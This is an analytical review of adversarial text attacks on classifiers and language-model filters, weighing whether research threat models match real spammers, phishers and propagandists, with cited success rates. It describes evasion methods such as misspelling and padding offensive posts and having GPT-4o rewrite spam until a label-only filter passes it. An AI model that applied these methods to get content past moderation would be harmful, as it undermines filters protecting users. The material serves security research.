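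*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) urges caution about attributing such failures to memorisation, because sensitivity to wording can look the same. The models it tested sometimes answered the original question correctly and failed on a paraphrase, but in many other cases the reverse happened. Since rewording can also correct errors, a random paraphrase may change many individual answers but have little effect on a model's average accuracy. An attacker benefits by choosing, for each question, a wording that the model answers incorrectly.

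When the change in accuracy is small, the model's answers to the original and altered versions of each question have to be compared in pairs. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) makes this point about models that have been compressed or otherwise optimised, and likens it to testing the same patients before and after a treatment. Suppose paraphrasing 100 questions lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 86%, with five correct answers lost and one gained. Treating the two results as independent gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which is larger than the drop. Comparing the answers question by question gives a standard error of 2.4 points, so the same data provide stronger evidence of a real decline.

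## Whether real attackers fit this description

The case for treating these attacks as a security threat rests on five premises. Companies hide the internals of the models they deploy but let outsiders send queries. The answers include confidence scores. Queries are costly, so the attacker can't send many. People read the altered text, so it has to look natural. The text also has to keep its meaning, because a spammer gains nothing from a message that gets past the filter but no longer advertises anything.

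Three papers question how well these premises describe real attackers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, set out the limits real attackers face, using examples mostly from images and video. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, asked similar questions about text. The main evidence of what attackers do comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, who work at universities and companies including Meta. They conclude that real attackers "use simple tactics", and that security staff have therefore given adversarial examples little priority.

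### Models that hide their internals but answer queries

The assumption of query access fits commercial language services well, since anyone with an account can send a text and get an answer without seeing the model. But many classifiers are part of a larger system, and an outsider sees only what the whole system does.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The outer layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The verdict draws on several layers and takes time, so someone whose post disappears can't tell which layer removed it or whether a model was involved. Research seldom reflects this. The researchers counted 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against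 them, among 1,549 from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of those 88, 78 considered only deep learning.

Other systems don't answer queries from outsiders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about network intrusion detectors, which monitor traffic for signs of a break-in and don't need to accept queries from outsiders.

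An attacker who gets no direct answer from the target can often find out indirectly. A spammer can open an account with the same email provider, send messages to it and see which ones reach the inbox. This is slower than using an API, and the provider may filter each account differently, but the spammer still gets a label for each message. The premise is therefore reasonable if it means only that the attacker can eventually find out whether a text got through. An attacker who learns nothing from the target can still prepare texts on a substitute model and hope that they also fool the target.

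### Answers that include confidence scores

Chen and colleagues reject the premise that people attacking content filters can see the model's scores. They want security research to assume label-only access, because someone who posts an offensive message learns whether it appeared but not how close the filter came to blocking it. They also doubt that score access suits any other purpose, because a company testing its own model can see the parameters too, so it doesn't need to rely on scores alone.

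That second argument seems right for outsiders trying to get past a filter, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Some commercial services return scores, and a company that builds a product on another company's model can use them to test the model without seeing its parameters.

To test how well existing attacks work without scores, Chen and colleagues collected ten datasets for security tasks and attacked BERT classifiers using only the predicted labels. They also wrote ROCKET, a program that makes crude changes, such as misspellings and stray words, to imitate people who know nothing about language technology. The table gives success rates on five of the datasets, with the average number of queries in brackets.

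| Text the classifier should catch | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | ROCKET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy news | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| Computer-generated reviews | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 97.2% (37) |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| Spam email | 0.2% (962) | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |
| Emails with sensitive information | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |

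TextFooler, which normally fools BERT on most film reviews, did badly on every task. Losing access to scores only partly explains this, because the tasks were different too. On the spam dataset, BERT correctly classified 99.3% of the unaltered texts, and no attack succeeded more than 2.2% of the time. All five published attacks in the comparison were designed to use scores, so their results don't show how well an attack designed to use only labels would have done. ROCKET's results suggest that an attacker without scores can still succeed on some tasks, with fewer than 40 queries per text.

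### Queries that are costly

Chen and colleagues side with earlier researchers on this premise. They rank a low number of queries among an attacker's main goals and think attacks that need hundreds of queries per text are unlikely in practice.

Large criminal groups may have less reason to limit their queries. *Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, who worked on the company's defences, describes phishers, fraudsters and spammers as well funded, with skilled full-time staff, hijacked accounts and access to global networks of infected computers. Such a group could spread thousands of queries over thousands of accounts.

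A query count also leaves out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker with little time might well have preferred the third-place solution. Of the 88 research papers, only three gave a cost in money, and none included the cost of human effort.

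Attackers have little financial reason to limit their queries. The attack by Sultana and colleagues, in which language models rewrite a text in up to eight rounds, cost an average of 7 cents per text with GPT-4o. A simpler version cost 1.5 cents. At those rates, 1,000 texts would cost $70 with the full attack or $15 with the simpler one.

The risk of detection is a better reason for attackers to limit their queries. Facebook's outer layers of defense, for example, are partly meant to block attackers who send many queries. Sending more queries is therefore riskier when a provider watches for them, but the number of queries is a poor measure of the money and effort an attack takes.

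### Text that must pass human readers

Papers on adversarial images often assume that the change must go unnoticed. Gilmer and colleagues tested this assumption by sorting attacks according to what the attacker can submit.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no one can detect | No compelling example found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
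| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that has to fool a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Any input with the required kind of content | Spam that carries an advertisement |
| Any input at all | Whatever makes a stolen phone's face recognition unlock it |

One search found no convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes. A less noticeable change can help, for example by letting an attack run longer before anyone stops it, but an attacker who can't make the change undetectable will use one that people can see.

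In the boxing example, the attacker streams a pay-per-view match to people who haven't paid, while an automated system looks for streams that match the original. The viewers want the attacker to succeed, and they don't mind strange cropping or a wide border as long as they can follow the fight.

Offensive messages can have a willing audience too. Chen and colleagues compare two ways of altering a crude joke about a toaster. The synonym attack PWWS replaced "toaster" with "wassailer" and "place" with "topographic". The simple method split a swear word with a space and added "peace peace peace" at the end. The second version looks odder at a glance, but anyone can still understand the joke. They conclude that people who want to get past a filter care more about delivering the message than about fluency or keeping the changes small.

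Tonni and colleagues reply that in some cases the attacker wants to deceive the reader. A fake review is useless if shoppers think a computer wrote it, and a phishing email has to look plausible to its victim. Chen and colleagues had partly conceded this. They say that spam and fake news are better at getting the response the attacker wants when they read naturally, and that fluency should give way only when it conflicts with the main goals.

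Even when the audience is willing, a text may have to pass screening first. *Perturbations in the Wild* notes that well-defended systems often use software or human reviewers to find and remove altered text. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), doubts that misspelled or ungrammatical text could fool a real system, because people and grammar checkers easily spot the errors. ROCKET's success against BERT is evidence against so general a claim, although no grammar checker or reviewer screened BERT's input.

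How natural the text must look depends on who reads it. Accomplices only need to understand it, but the intended victims of a fraud must also believe it, and some readers in both groups become suspicious more easily than others. A single fluency threshold for every attack can't reflect these differences.

### Meaning that must survive

Judging whether a text has kept its meaning requires an original to compare it with. In most experiments, the researcher picks that original from a dataset and the attacker has to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that real attackers usually choose their own starting point or do without one. Some spammers, for example, design an image from scratch to carry their advertisement past the filter. The image has to show the reader the offer but doesn't have to match any earlier message.

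Requiring similarity to an original is too strict a test for such an attacker, but it can also be too lenient. Sultana and colleagues read the spam that the simpler version of their program had rewritten with Llama-3-70B and found that many messages were much shorter and contained only fragments of the original. The similarity model had still given them high scores. On one spam dataset, this version succeeded 74.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the full program, which kept more of the content.

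Chen and colleagues asked people to score, out of 2, whether the altered text still carried the attacker's message. On toxic messages, ROCKET's texts scored 1.98, TextFooler's 0.87 and BERT-Attack's 0.35. BERT-Attack's 56.8% success rate on hateful tweets therefore probably includes many tweets that were no longer hateful.

Some attackers have a fixed message. Someone pirating a boxing match has to show that match, and a propagandist may want a fact-checking system to accept one specific false claim. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) studies the propagandist's case. It requires the rewritten claim to make the same core assertion as the original, which is close to what the propagandist needs. In most other cases, the attacker has to preserve only the part of the text that serves their purpose,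 such as the offer, the insult or the link.

### Tests on commercial services and recent models

Attacks on commercial services go back at least to Papernot and colleagues' 2016 work on images. For text, Liu, Xu and colleagues tested an attack on Google's and Alibaba's language services in *SSPAttack* (2023), using label-only access. Their altered texts scored 80.3% for similarity on Google's service, with 7.7% of the words changed, and 84.1% on Alibaba's, with 6.1% changed. TextHoaxer, an earlier attack, scored 74.8% and 77.7%. These figures measure the quality of the altered texts, not how often the attack succeeded. HQA-Attack reached similar scores on the two services, and SEP-Attack later fooled both on most reviews.

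These tests show that attacks can work outside the laboratory, on models the researchers could not inspect. They are weaker evidence of how criminals behave. The reviews in the SEP-Attack test, for instance, had no filter to get past, and Chen and colleagues complain that research on text attacks relies far too much on sentiment and entailment tasks where nobody has a motive to cheat.

More recent work uses language models as filters. Sultana and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite texts that two models from 2024 had caught, and the attacker saw only labels.

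| Text the classifier should catch | Success against GPT-4o | Success against Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5% | 53.1% |
| Spam, second dataset | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Hateful or offensive posts | 96.8% | 93.1% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 53.0% |
| False news claims | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The success rates are probably too high, since some of the rewrites no longer contained the abuse or links. The targets were also models with only a written instruction, without the other layers that a company like Facebook adds.

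An older attack, PromptAttack, also uses a language model, but it makes unguided changes such as typos, synonym swaps and general paraphrases. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of these texts. This limits how far Chen and colleagues' results with BERT can be extended, since typos and other crude edits that fool an older classifier may do little to a newer one. Language models also weaken their argument that complex attacks require expertise most attackers lack, because an attacker can now ask a model to do the rewriting.

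Bethany and colleagues tested attacks on four whole pipelines that check a claim by finding evidence and comparing the claim with it. The attacker may send ten queries and learns only whether the system judged the claim true or false. One language model rewrites the claim, and a second revises the instructions after each failure. This setting keeps four of the five premises and drops the confidence scores.

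The attack succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims, with a margin of error of about 4 points, against the three modern pipelines, which use language models. A single rewriting model, without the second one to guide it, succeeded on 14.55% to 35.92%, so most of the successes did not depend on learning from failures. The fourth pipeline, an older system that looks up evidence by matching words, failed on 97.02% of claims. A rewrite that avoids the original's wording could easily stop such a system from finding the right evidence.

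TextFooler and three similar attacks succeeded against the modern pipelines at most 3.90% of the time. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because these attacks need scores and their texts therefore had to be prepared on substitute models. The gap thus reflects both the rewriting of whole sentences and access to any feedback from the target. They link success to how a pipeline finds evidence, how closely it ties the search to the comparison, and its original accuracy. These explanations are hard to separate with only four pipelines. A defence based on patterns in the successful rewrites cut the success rate by up to 65.18%.

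### What attackers have done

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a successful one looks like an ordinary classifier mistake and the victim may have nothing unusual to report. On whether real attackers use gradients, the researchers write that "we cannot prove it (yet)".

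They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades. Attackers can therefore make a modern detector uncertain without using a search algorithm, though this uncertainty doesn't mean that every page got through.

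The evidence that old tricks are enough matters more for black-box attacks than the claim in the paper's title. A black-box attacker never sees the target's gradients, so proof that nobody computes them would not count against most of the attacks in this field. But if old tricks are enough, attackers have no reason to run a careful search for synonyms.

The phishing pages are the only dated case here that comes from an attacked company's records. Gilmer et al. and Chen et al. describe other attacks as common practice, without naming attackers or counting cases. The next table compares all these attacks with the five premises. Its entries are partly inferred from each attacker's goal.

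| Case | Hidden model that answers | Scores | Costly queries | Must look natural | Meaning must survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages, July 2022 | Hidden; answers unknown | No evidence | Unknown | Yes | Only the deception |
| Email spam | Yes, through test accounts | No | Partly | It helps | Only the offer |
| Offensive posts | Yes | No | Probably | No | Yes |
| Pirated broadcasts | Yes, since the stream stays up or stops | No | Unknown | No | Yes |

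None of the four cases clearly fits more than three of the premises, and none shows any sign that the attacker saw confidence scores. Two involve more than plain text, since a phishing page includes layout and images and a broadcast is video. The cases are evidence of how attackers behave towards automated filters in general, but not of how often anyone swaps synonyms to fool a language model.

### A forecast of attacks or a controlled test

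Researchers use the threat model either to forecast what attackers will do or to run a controlled test of a model, and they often don't say which. In a controlled test, the researcher varies the wording, keeps the meaning fixed and checks whether the answer changes. A forum post, *unsolved research problems vs real world threat models*, says that many papers introduce new kinds of adversarial example without really explaining why. Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint but accept that synonym attacks are useful for testing robustness, even if no criminal would use them.

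The threat model has problems as a forecast of real attacks beyond its five premises. One is that attackers may have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues discuss research on stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also finds that attackers have other methods. A spammer, for example, might prefer to send the message from a hijacked account that the recipient trusts.

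Experiments also usually attack a fixed model, but real spam filters change over years as their owners and spammers respond to each other. If an attacker produces texts by a procedure that doesn't depend on the filter, the filter's owner can collect examples and train on them. An attacker who keeps adapting to the new filter is harder to stop but has to repeat the search each time, and a success rate measured on one day doesn't account for that repeated work.

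The objections to the five premises have different consequences for the two uses.

| Premise | As a forecast | As a controlled test |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden model that answers queries | Often true only of the whole system, and the answer may come late | Optional, because the owner can look inside |
| Confidence scores | Doubtful for content filters | No difficulty, because the owner can see them |
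| Costly queries | True where providers watch for them, but a count omits time and skill | A fixed budget puts attacks on equal terms |
| Natural text | Depends on who reads it | Keeps the test close to what ordinary users write |
| Unchanged meaning | Often too strict | Essential, because otherwise the correct answer may change |

Preserving meaning is therefore the easiest requirement to dispute as a prediction of what real attackers will do, but the hardest to drop when testing a model. The opposite is true of the requirement to avoid visible errors. The 2019 survey accepts misspelled and ungrammatical examples for making a model more robust, but considers them of little use against a real system.

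Resistance to synonym swaps is a useful test, but a model that passes it may still be vulnerable to cruder attacks. When Chen and colleagues added defences to their classifiers, ROCKET and another program that alters single characters consistently beat the attacks that replace words. Training against unlikely attacks can also cause a classifier to make more mistakes on ordinary, unaltered inputs. Gilmer and colleagues question whether anyone should want to accept those mistakes in exchange for resistance to tiny malicious changes.
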